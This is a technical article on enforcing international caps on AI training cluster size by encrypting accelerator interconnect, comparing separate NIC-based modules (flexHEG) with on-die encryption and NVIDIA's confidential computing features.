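# Inline encryption of accelerator interconnect as a limit on large AI training clusters

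## How AI accelerators are linked and what an inline encryption module does

Inline encryption of accelerator interconnect is a proposed way to enforce an international limit on the size of AI training clusters. Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which constantly exchange data. Under the proposal, a treaty would cap the number of accelerators that may work together without approval. Each accelerator would connect to the others through an inline module, a device outside the chip that encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts data arriving. Only modules in an approved cluster would receive matching keys, so accelerators in an unapproved cluster could not read one another's data even if they were wired together.

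*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting all traffic that leaves a high-performance AI chip and using the supply of keys to limit how many chips can connect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes encryption part of a broader design with a monitoring component, the interlock, on the accelerator's main data path. Keys are attractive partly because whoever approves them has a full list of the chips in the cluster, while no single component in a data center can easily count them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's main processor (CPU) has information about its own network ports but may have none about the wider layout. Network cards and switches have information only about the devices plugged directly into them.

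### What the chips exchange

Large AI models are trained on many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate that training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up to 10.8 terabytes of memory, counting only the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the running statistics that training keeps about them. NVIDIA's H100, the standard accelerator of that period, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much data takes 135 of them. Time is the harder limit. Patel and Nishball also estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 chips of the generation before the H100, which would have taken a single such chip about five thousand years.

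Developers divide the work among chips in several ways at once, and each puts a different load on the links. In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each training step, the copies must add up their gradients, the numbers that indicate how to change each weight, so that they all make the same update. Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across chips, which then have to merge their intermediate results, called activations, several times per layer, and this requires high bandwidth and very short delays. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers and passes activations from one chip to the next, which loads the links heavily but less than tensor parallelism does. The network also carries weights when a chip fails, because most leading laboratories have the replacement copy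 the current weights from another chip's memory.

Patel and Nishball describe how companies fit these methods to their wiring. Tensor parallelism stays inside a server, pipeline parallelism runs between nearby servers, and data parallelism connects the large "islands" of a cluster, where bandwidth is scarcest. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the network between islands was seven times slower than the network within them. The traffic that joins thousands of chips in a single training run is therefore the lightest of the three. It consists of gradients, which a module meant to keep clusters small has to block above all, and which developers can also reduce most easily.

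### From one chip's memory to another's

When one H100 sends a block of activations to another in the same eight-GPU server, the data starts in the memory stacked beside the first GPU's processor. It travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between accelerators, and passes through a switch chip to the second GPU's memory. Links of this kind form the scale-up network. The switches can also add together numbers from several accelerators and send back the sum, which reduces traffic but requires the switches to read the numbers.

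Data going to another server takes a slower path. It first crosses PCIe, the general-purpose connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server, to a network interface controller (NIC). In the H100 clusters that Patel and Nishball describe, each GPU has its own NIC, connected through a PCIe switch. The NIC sends the data over InfiniBand or Ethernet, through one or more layers of switches, to a NIC in the other server. The data then crosses PCIe again into the second GPU's memory. The network between these NICs is called the scale-out network, or backend. PCIe also connects the GPU to the CPU, and most clusters have a separate frontend network for storage and for traffic to and from outside the cluster.

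The table compares the H100 with NVIDIA's current-generation Rubin GPU, as sold in the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The H100's memory and link speeds come from the NVIDIA datasheet. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Rubin has a fifth-generation PCIe interface, like the H100's, which NVIDIA (2022) lists at 128 GB/s. Rubin's NIC figure comes from WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

| Path, per accelerator | H100 | Rubin | What the figure counts |
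|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Total |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s | Both directions |
| Direct link to CPU (NVLink-C2C) | None in standard servers | 1.8 TB/s per pair of GPUs | Both directions |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s | Both directions |
| NIC | 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) | 1.6 Tb/s (200 GB/s) | One direction |

Bandwidth units are easy to confuse. Chip makers quote memory, NVLink and PCIe in bytes per second (B), while network engineers use bits (b), and a byte is eight bits. NVLink and PCIe figures also add the two directions together, whereas a 400 Gb/s NIC can send and receive 400 Gb/s at the same time. In one direction, the H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s and its NIC carries 50 GB/s, a ratio of nine, though a reader comparing the quoted "900" and "400" could think NVLink was only about twice as fast. On Rubin the ratio is seven and a half.

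Published figures for Rubin also differ because NVIDIA lowered them in the autumn of 2026, as *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported. The earlier figures were 22 TB/s for memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Even after the cut, bandwidth rises steeply from one generation to the next. Blackwell Ultra, the generation between the two in the table, has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink and an 800 Gb/s NIC, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). A module that only just kept pace with an H100's NIC would handle a quarter of what a Rubin GPU can send.

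### How encryption keeps a chip out

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the arithmetic is simple enough for dedicated circuits to perform at the full speed of a fast link. However, the key must reach the receiver without anyone else learning it. Public-key encryption solves this problem but requires much more computation. Each device has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which stays inside the device and is the only key that can decrypt the message. Practical systems use public-key encryption to deliver a temporary symmetric key, called a session key, and symmetric encryption for everything afterwards. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each node generates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, only to approved recipients, which shuts out any chip that does not receive the key.

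For the data itself they propose AES-GCM, a standard cipher mode that many NICs already have circuits for. AES is a cipher that scrambles 16-byte blocks under a key. In this mode the sender does not run the data through AES at all. It runs a nonce (a number it must use only once) and a counter through AES, and combines the result with the data by exclusive-or, an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the result has a 1:

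C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

Here P_i is the i-th block of data, C_i is its encrypted form, K is the key, N is the nonce and i is the counter. A receiver with the key computes the same AES output and XORs it with C_i to restore the data. Because the AES output does not depend on the data, hardware can compute it before the data arrive and can work on many blocks at once.

Encrypting the data would not by itself stop an attacker from altering it, because flipping a bit of C_i flips the same bit of P_i. AES-GCM therefore attaches an authentication tag, a short check value that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards any message whose tag does not match. The tag can also protect information that must stay unencrypted, such as the address a switch needs to forward a packet. Tags matter as much as secrecy for limiting cluster size, because they prevent an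 unapproved accelerator from contributing gradients, while secrecy prevents it from reading the cluster's.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a sender must not reuse a nonce with the same key even once. If it does, an eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted messages to cancel the AES output (C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′), leaving a combination of the two originals that is often easy to separate. The eavesdropper can also work out the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new tags. A module must therefore keep its nonce count no matter when someone cuts its power. It must also have no unencrypted mode, because the owner would switch to it.

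### Where a module could sit

On NVLink, a module would cover the heaviest traffic, the constant merging of activations in tensor parallelism, and it could enforce a cap of only a few chips. It would have to process 3 TB/s (24 terabits per second) for every Rubin GPU. A switch that adds numbers in transit has to read them, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would need their own keys to decrypt the data and encrypt the sum. The larger weakness is that traffic between racks goes through their NICs and bypasses NVLink, so a hundred racks, each within the cap, could still train one model.

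A module on the PCIe connection would do better in an H100 server, where PCIe carries everything that leaves the accelerator except NVLink traffic. It would cover both the path to the NIC and the detour that O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which data goes over PCIe to the CPU and from there to other chips. But the CPU launches the accelerator's computations and loads its training data, so it needs to read some of this traffic. That means giving keys to a machine that the owner programs. This placement looks worse on Rubin. If ServeTheHome is right about Rubin's PCIe interface, that interface carries 64 GB/s in each direction, while the NICs carry 200 GB/s. Most of the scale-out traffic must then reach the NICs by another route, perhaps over the direct link to the CPU, and the module would miss it.

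The remaining option is to put the module at the edge of the scale-out network, next to the NIC or in place of it. Petrie and Aarne consider this promising for existing accelerators, because an owner can swap a NIC without redesigning the chip. The module would encrypt the gradients and pipeline activations that pass between servers. On Rubin, this traffic runs at less than a seventh of NVLink's rate. The module would not cover traffic that stays on the scale-up network, so the smallest cluster it could restrict is eight H100s or one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. That hardly matters if the treaty's cap is in the thousands.

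Google's TPUs are harder to cover because they have their own fast interconnect. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that it joined up to 8,960 chips before any data reached an ordinary network, so a module at the network's edge would not affect a training run on that many chips. The frontend network also needs modules, because training traffic could otherwise use it to bypass them. They also report that one major firm already used frontend Ethernet to train across several InfiniBand islands, and that Google relied on the frontend for all training that spanned more than one pod.

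### The adversary

Link encryption ordinarily serves an owner who wants to protect traffic between two machines from outsiders. Here the adversary is a state that owns both machines and the link between them, and can take any of them to a laboratory. It has little reason to attack AES when it can try to extract the keys stored in the module or connect the chips without the module.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, which cheat while claiming to comply with a treaty, from overt ones, which have openly broken with it. A covert state might assign hundreds of specialists to defeat the protection, but it has to hide their work from inspectors and foreign intelligence, so a casing that reveals tampering may be enough to deter it. An overt state could assign thousands of experts to find one flaw and then strip the protection from its accelerators one after another, so the hardware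 has to disable itself before the attacker gets through. A cap on cluster size needs this self-disabling hardware if it is to survive an open break with the treaty.

How many modules an attacker has to defeat depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a model's weights might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions. Evading a cap on cluster size may take relatively few, since O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass gradients between supposedly separate clusters.

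The state under inspection also fears sabotage, because a rival may have designed or manufactured the module on every link of its most valuable computers. Petrie and Aarne take seriously the possibility of a hidden function that halts the accelerators on a signal, or introduces small errors that spoil training for no apparent reason. They compare the latter to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The rival has grounds for suspicion too, because the inspected state could plant a weakness for its own later use if it helps to design the module. Existing products offer limited reassurance to either side. Petrie and Aarne noted that, as of April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its own encrypted-computing feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

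## The case for a separate module that holds the cluster's keys

Two states that suspect each other of sabotage are unlikely to agree that any particular AI accelerator is trustworthy, because its design is a trade secret and its maker replaces it every year or two. The argument for a separate module is that it removes the need for this agreement. If all traffic between an accelerator and other machines passes through a small module, and only that module holds the keys, inspectors can concentrate on the module and largely ignore how the accelerator works inside.

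Petrie and Aarne argue for a separate module in their proposal for flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Their design combines a guarantee processor, which checks rules and controls the keys, with a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals tampering or responds to it. In the strongest version, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock. Engineers then do not have to understand or trust the chip's internals, so they can adapt the module to a new type of accelerator more quickly, and the chip's maker has less to disclose.

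### What inspectors would have to check

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the proposal, favored a separate chip partly because a rival state with little insight into how a company designs and manufactures its accelerators would probably find one easier to audit than a processor inside a closed-source accelerator. The same chip could also serve several kinds of accelerator, so auditors would not have to start again with each one.

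The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen finished chips and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the rules on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure might make a hidden addition easier to spot. A third option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on any answer that at least two of them give, though one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

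In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe how rivals might build trust in a design that one side had already put into commercial use. Experts from the other side would review each design decision and investigate any that the designers could not justify, while laboratories took sample devices apart to check them against the documents. Petrie and colleagues add that nobody could reasonably believe such a device was flawless before it had been widely used, so early versions would still need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each device's owner and location.

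A cap on cluster size is simpler for the guarantee processor to enforce than most of the rules flexHEG's designers have in mind. To limit the total computation used to produce a model, or to detect a particular training method, the processor has to track what the accelerators are calculating, and Petrie and Aarne expect the tools for recording that to take about 24 person-years to develop. To enforce a cap, it needs only a list of chips and a way to deliver keys to them. The authority that approves the list learns which accelerators are working together but nothing about the model. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues suggested that the cap could also be a safeguard against overreach, because owners who objected to later rules could always return their chips to a permanent minimum rule that limited only cluster size.

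### Why the network card is the favored place

The interlock can be inside or outside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list four positions for it: a block of circuits on the accelerator die, a chiplet (a small separate die) beside it, part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate component that acts as a network relay or switch. The closer the interlock is to the die, the more data it has to handle. Space is also tighter near the die, because the layout there affects how quickly the chip can reach its memory.

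Adding circuits inside the chip package would probably take longer than retrofitting a separate device. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add new circuits to all the leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Work that started when they published, in April 2025, would take full effect between about 2029 and 2033. They think a retrofitted device could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. A retrofit could also cover accelerators in countries that may not buy NVIDIA's newest chips, and new types of accelerator that appear shortly before a treaty.

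Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising of the parts that outsiders could modify. Besides its encryption circuits, it often has programmable processors that could check the rules. Data center owners can also buy it from someone other than the accelerator's maker, as Amazon was doing for its racks of 72 NVIDIA GPUs. Petrie and Aarne set aside two to four person-years to find out whether existing NICs would suffice, and 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor that any manufacturer could build into a NIC. The NIC should ideally encrypt at 800 or 1,600 Gb/s. The NICs serving one Rubin GPU now carry 1,600 Gb/s together.

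In the arrangement that Petrie and Aarne prefer, the guarantee processor controls the encryption circuits and can read a buffer on the data path, while the rest of the card does the fast packet handling. The part that holds the keys can therefore stay small. The auditors' work shrinks slightly less, since they must still establish that the rest of the card cannot send data around the encryption circuits.

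The argument has two weak points. First, the accelerator can be a black box to inspectors only if the module covers every path out of it, and a NIC covers only one. With a NIC-based module, inspectors would have to learn enough about the accelerator to account for its other connections. Second, as Petrie and colleagues pointed out in 2024, if factories make the accelerator and the module separately, someone can divert accelerators before the two are joined and obtain unrestricted chips. They propose pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without its own module. But the accelerator's maker would have to build that in, which gives up some of the independence that made a separate module attractive. Cooperation would be hard to avoid in any case, because large cloud companies have their own network hardware and cluster configuration systems, which Petrie and Aarne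 expect would be possible but costly to replace.

### How a cluster forms

Suppose a company owns 4,096 accelerators, each behind its own module, and has permission to join 1,024 of them into one cluster. Petrie and Aarne's protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph that lists every device in the cluster by a unique ID and shows which devices may send data to which others. If each of the 1,024 may send to all the rest, the graph has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 one-way connections.
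2. The guarantee processor in each module reads the graph and lists the devices it will send to, which in this case is 1,023 IDs.
3. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices on its list. In the version with outside approval, it asks a governance system for permission to send to them, and the reply contains an approval certificate and the keys. The permission can include limits on bandwidth or time. In the decentralized version, the processor finds the keys in a table stored on the device and asks nobody.
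4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuits on its outgoing path. The cluster now has 1,024 session keys, one per sender.
5. Each guarantee processor encrypts, or "wraps", its session key with the public key of each recipient and sends out the results. With 1,023 wrapped copies from each of 1,024 modules, the cluster makes 1,047,552 deliveries, one for every connection in the graph.
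6. Each recipient unwraps the keys with its private key. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with each sender.
7. Each recipient loads the approved keys into the circuits on its incoming path, and training traffic can begin.

The other 3,072 accelerators receive no wrapped keys. If the operator connects them to the same switches, they may receive copies of the cluster's packets, which consist of a readable address, encrypted data and an authentication tag. They can measure the volume and timing of the traffic, but they cannot decrypt the data. Intercepting the wrapped keys sent in step 5 would not change this, because each can be unwrapped only with a private key inside another module. These accelerators also cannot contribute gradients, because the approved modules have no session key for them and would discard whatever they sent.

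That last protection depends on the check in step 6, which is optional in the protocol. An approved module's public key isn't secret, so an excluded device could use it to wrap a session key of its own and send that to the module. A module that skipped the check might load the key and start accepting the device's data. A treaty would have to make the check compulsory.

The encryption itself doesn't limit the cluster to 1,024 accelerators. In the decentralized version, the operator could declare a graph of all 4,096, and every module's table would contain the keys it needed. The table's purpose is to prove that each public key belongs to a genuine module. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the modules' manufacture should publish its own copy, so that anyone can check the copies against each other for discrepancies. Either the governance system in step 3 or a rule inside the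 guarantee processors has to limit the cluster's size.

Petrie and colleagues described a rule of the latter kind in 2024. It adapts a "fixed set" proposal by Kulp and others, under which chips have fast links only within a pre-authorized group, or pod. By default, each chip communicates with others at very low bandwidth. When a user asks for a cluster, the chips confirm that they all have the same list of members and that the members' combined computing speed is below a threshold. They then open fast links within the group and keep the slow limit for everything else. Counting computing speed instead of chips prevents an owner from evading the cap by switching to faster chips. The slow limit could apply to average bandwidth over several days, so that users can load data quickly at the start and collect results at the end. Backups could also leave at full speed if only the same cluster could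 decrypt them.

Delivering keys takes little time at this scale. Each guarantee processor wraps 1,023 keys and unwraps 1,023, which would take about two seconds even if each operation took a millisecond. But the number of deliveries grows with the square of the cluster's size. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about ten billion if each could send to all the others. Petrie and Aarne expect that the public-key work could become significant in very large clusters, and note that a central approval service would reduce it. Most training needs far fewer connections. If the 1,024 accelerators added up their gradients around a ring, each passing a partial sum to the next, that traffic would need only 1,024 deliveries.

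### One key per sender

The obvious alternative to one key per sender is a separate key for every pair of devices. For 1,024 accelerators, that takes 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 keys instead of 1,024. These totals slightly overstate the advantage of per-sender keys. Each module stores about a thousand keys under either scheme, and the pairwise scheme needs only half as many deliveries because one key serves a pair in both directions.

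Using one key per sender saves the most work during training, when one accelerator often sends the same data to many others, for example to distribute updated weights. The module encrypts the data once, and every recipient can decrypt the same packets. With pairwise keys, it would have to encrypt the data 1,023 times, each time under a different key. Petrie and Aarne chose one key per sender for this reason.

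The drawback is that a single compromised module exposes much more. In the pairwise scheme, an attacker who extracts one module's keys can read only the traffic to and from that module. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the module holds the session key of every device that sends to it, which in the example means the whole cluster. The attacker can read everything those devices send, including messages to other devices, and can impersonate them, because the key used to check a sender's AES-GCM tags can also be used to forge them. One stolen set of keys could therefore let accelerators excluded by a cap on cluster size follow the training run and contribute to it while posing as approved ones.

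Petrie and Aarne offer a partial remedy for the forgeries. Only the holder of a private key can create a digital signature with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. Each module would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data it sent, and would periodically sign a combined hash of everything sent since its last signature. Recipients would compare this hash with the data they had received. A forger with only the session key could not produce a matching signature, so recipients would detect the forgery at the next check. The scheme would also have to distinguish forgeries from packets lost in normal operation.

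The remedy does not prevent eavesdropping or stop forged data from reaching the accelerators between signatures. New session keys would shut out an attacker who had stolen only the old ones, but an attacker who had the module's private key could unwrap the new keys until somebody noticed and removed that module from the approved list.

### Switches that add up gradients

The scheme becomes more complicated when switches add up gradients in transit, as NVIDIA's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) lets them do, because adding encrypted numbers does not give a usable sum. Suppose two accelerators send the gradients 3 and 5, and AES-GCM combines them by exclusive-or with the masks 6 and 9. The encrypted values are 5 and 12, which add up to 17. The correct sum is 8, but removing the first mask from 17 gives 23, removing the second gives 24, and removing both gives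 30. The authentication tags would not match either.

Petrie and Aarne therefore require such switches to become flexHEG nodes, each with its own guarantee processor, key pair and place in the declared graph. This would greatly reduce the number of keys. If the 1,024 accelerators sat under 32 adding switches, with 32 accelerators per switch and one more switch above those, the gradient traffic would need 2,112 key deliveries instead of a million.

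But each of these switches would be a more valuable target than any accelerator's module. A compromised switch could leak the summed gradients, which are all an excluded accelerator needs to keep its copy of the model up to date. It could also add gradients from excluded accelerators to the total, which would still carry a valid tag and signature from a trusted device. A switch is also a large, fast, proprietary chip, so it would be harder to audit than the simpler separate module. The operator could turn the feature off and have the accelerators add the gradients themselves, but this would increase network traffic.

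### The nearest built systems

A research prototype from 2024 is built much like the proposed module. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zürich, describes a "security controller" for cloud customers who want to run private work on accelerators that have no encryption or isolation of their own. The controller sits in a container with a group of these accelerators and connects to them by PCIe. Sensors in the container detect tampering and trigger a reset that clears the devices. The customer's main program runs elsewhere, on a processor with built-in protection. All data between that processor and the accelerators passes through the controller, which encrypts and decrypts it with AES-GCM.

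The setup resembles Petrie and Aarne's protocol. The customer submits a list of the devices a job needs. The controller checks that the unprotected accelerators are free, resets them to their factory settings, and collects signed evidence of the hardware and firmware on the other devices. It then agrees on a key with the customer and records in a table which accelerators belong to the job. Unlike in Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each key serves a whole job rather than one sender. Accelerators in the same container exchange data without encryption, and the controller only checks that both belong to the same job. When data crosses to another container, the controllers encrypt it. The tamper-detecting container protects data that Petrie and Aarne would protect with cryptography, and it also stops the cloud provider from wiring accelerators directly to one another.

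Dhar and colleagues laid out the controller's data-handling circuits for a 28-nanometer process. The circuits occupy 0.46 mm² and run at 870 MHz. The setup functions ran on an FPGA. In tests that combined real machines with simulated parts, the controller and the associated encryption slowed storage and database work by about 2% to 4%. The largest slowdown for AI work was 5.3%, for a batch of 16 images on a Huawei accelerator. The accelerator took 11.76 milliseconds to process that batch and the controller took 11 microseconds, so nearly all of the slowdown must have come from other parts of the system. Dhar and colleagues report that HETEE, an earlier design with a controller on every data path, more than doubled the running time of one image-recognition model.

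These results are weak evidence about training, because every AI test used an already trained model to classify images. Accelerators doing this receive images and return short answers, without exchanging gradients. The paper's calculation that one controller circuit could serve 2,236 accelerators assumes a model so slow that about 5.4 megabytes of images per second keeps an accelerator busy. For a faster model, the same calculation gives 53 accelerators. The NICs of a single Rubin GPU can send 200 GB/s, about 37,000 times the slow model's rate. One controller circuit handles about 13 GB/s, slightly more than a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, so matching those NICs would take about 15 circuits for each direction of traffic.

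Amazon's Nitro cards are already in commercial use, but Amazon built them for a simpler task. According to Petrie and Aarne, Amazon moves security-sensitive operations off the server's main processor and onto a network card, which forms a hardware boundary between different customers' virtual machines. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that Amazon was also working on custom NICs that could encrypt all the traffic between its AI servers. Nitro is good evidence that a large operator can use a card it designed as the security boundary in its data centers. It is weaker evidence that such a card could enforce a treaty, because Amazon designs the cards, runs the network and decides which machines may communicate.

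Dhar and colleagues assume that the security controller's adversary is a malicious cloud provider that can replace hardware and probe cables. The data center's owner would also be the adversary under a treaty. But in their case, the customer running the job wants the encryption to work, holds the key, and gains nothing by passing it to other machines. Under a treaty cap, the person running the job may be trying to enlarge the cluster, so the module has to keep its keys from its own user. Dhar and colleagues also trust the hardware's manufacturers and exclude hidden hardware functions and deliberate interruptions of service from their analysis. A treaty would have to account for both dangers, since a rival may have helped to design the module.

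## The case for encryption built into the accelerator

If a module outside the accelerator does the encryption, data is still readable on the wire between the two. A state that owns the data center could tap that wire or run it to another machine. On-die encryption removes this weak point because circuits on the accelerator encrypt the data before it reaches any external wire. The owner would then have to get the readable data out of the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on the chip would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits.

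On-die circuits also need no second set of fast ports, because they sit behind the ports the accelerator already has. A module on NVLink needs one set facing the accelerator and another facing the network. A Rubin GPU's NVLink runs at 3 TB/s, counting both directions (NVIDIA lowered the figure from 3.6 TB/s in the autumn of 2026), so the module would need 6 TB/s of port capacity just to pass the data through. The saving is smaller at the NIC, which has ports on both sides anyway.

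Built-in encryption also makes manufacturing easier to police. The factory makes the encryption circuits as part of the chip, so nobody can divert accelerators before a separate encryption module is attached.

The most practical argument is that chip makers already build encryption circuits for customers who want secrecy. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that the H100 had dedicated AES-GCM hardware for its PCIe traffic, and that NVLink would probably need the same hardware before several GPUs could process confidential data together. They inferred that future chips might include these circuits even if governments didn't ask for them. A treaty would then have to change who controls the circuits, which is easier than persuading every chip maker to add them.

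### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

Encryption limits a cluster only if some rule determines which chips receive keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe two such rules. One is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. It allows fast links only within a pre-authorized pod and slow ones outside it. Each pod relies on a hardware root of trust, a protected circuit that can confirm a chip's identity and firmware (the built-in code for its basic functions). The chips check for altered firmware and extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they find either.

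A fixed set of chips needs little supervision once it is in place, but operators of large clusters regularly have to replace failed chips. If a pod admits no new members, it shrinks with every failure. Allowing replacements requires a secure way to distinguish them from additions, a problem that O'Gara and colleagues leave open. The rule also fails if pods can train together over the slow links it permits.

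The adjustable cap doesn't assign chips to a permanent pod. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data with them. For example, one chip can send a random number to another, which signs it with a private key that never leaves that second chip. The first chip checks the signature, confirms that the matching public key belongs to an authorized chip, and counts the new connection toward its cap.

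To limit the size of a cluster, the chips have to count the members of the whole group, for example by confirming that they all hold the same list. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on the number of chips that each chip may communicate with, but that alone does not limit cluster size. If accelerators add up their gradients around a ring, each needs only two neighbors, so a cap of 1,023 partners per chip would not stop a ring of 4,096 accelerators, or even 40,000. O'Gara and colleagues also mention capping the total number of connected chips, which is closer to what a treaty needs.

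Only a trusted body such as a regulator could change the cap. The chips would check it periodically, and if the regulator had lowered it, they would restrict or shut down their links. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might broadcast false instructions to raise the cap. Digital signatures would defeat forged instructions, but an owner could save a genuine instruction that set a high cap and replay it later. To prevent this, each chip would have to store the number of the latest instruction and reject earlier ones. An owner could also block an instruction that lowers the cap from reaching the chips. Permission to use a high cap would therefore need an expiry date, after which a chip without a renewal would return to a low cap.

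Either rule could work without encryption if chips sent each other occasional random authentication challenges, but O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure. An owner could let an approved chip answer the challenges while an unapproved one supplied the data between challenges.

### What NVIDIA has built

NVIDIA calls its version of this technology confidential computing. It protects a customer's data and models while a machine is processing them, even from the company that runs the machine. NVIDIA has extended it to more links with each generation of chips.

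| Generation and mode | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic | GPUs protected together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encrypted | Not applicable | 1 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Unencrypted | 8 |
| Blackwell, eight-GPU server | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 |

NVIDIA first released the feature in 2023 for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works when a customer's virtual machine uses one GPU. Software on the CPU encrypts the data and places it in shared memory called the "bounce buffer". The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it. Anyone who taps the PCIe connection or reads the shared memory gets only encrypted data.

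Protected PCIe extended the feature to Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, all assigned to one customer. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic readable. In its announcement, NVIDIA said it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Elsewhere in their paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but this mode does not meet that requirement. It may be enough for a cloud customer who has all eight GPUs and worries mainly about software attacks, but not for a treaty, because the owner of the servers could tap the NVLink connections. NVIDIA's decision also suggests that a chip maker will drop encryption from its fastest links if the hardware cannot keep up.

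Blackwell, the next generation, has dedicated encryption hardware for NVLink. It runs at or near line rate, the full speed of the link, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. According to its release notes, NVIDIA's 580 driver offered the confidential mode on a single B200, a Blackwell GPU. A forum user who tried it with eight found that NVLink did not appear, and learned that support would come in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the feature for eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers and reports that running a trained model was 1% to 7.5% slower with the confidential mode on.

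This delay shows that a software release can activate encryption circuits in chips that customers already own. That is encouraging for a treaty, because states might be able to convert some installed accelerators without replacing them. The risk is that whoever controls the software may also control the encryption.

NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 has a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every internal connection and is the first to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink at that scale.

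By late 2026 many cloud companies supported NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA extended it in October to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud was adding support on its GB300 racks, and CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also supported it. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* also lists IBM Cloud, Lambda, SpaceXAI and several others as adopters. NVIDIA has also announced that its GPUs will help run Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud. These announcements show that the feature is for sale, but they are weak evidence of how many accelerators have it switched on.

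For a treaty, the main gap is between racks, because NVLink encryption stops at the edge of the rack and a cap in the thousands of accelerators has to control the scale-out traffic that passes through NICs. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode prevented third-party devices from reading GPU memory directly, and that NVIDIA might have to change this to support efficient confidential computing across many servers. Tech Edition reports that Vera Rubin racks can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s through DOCA, NVIDIA's software for programming its network hardware. This is closer to the NIC-based module than to on-die encryption. To control scale-out traffic itself, the accelerator would have to encrypt data before passing it to the NIC. Speed should not be the obstacle, since Rubin already encrypts its NVLink traffic, which runs at more than seven times the rate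 of its NICs.

### Other chip makers

The capabilities of other accelerators are much less clear. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's design with AMD's Helios rack, which is built around open standards, including UALink for links between accelerators. It gives no details of any encryption on Helios. Even if a standard provides for encryption, the feature may be optional, and a chip maker may leave it out or sell chips with it switched off.

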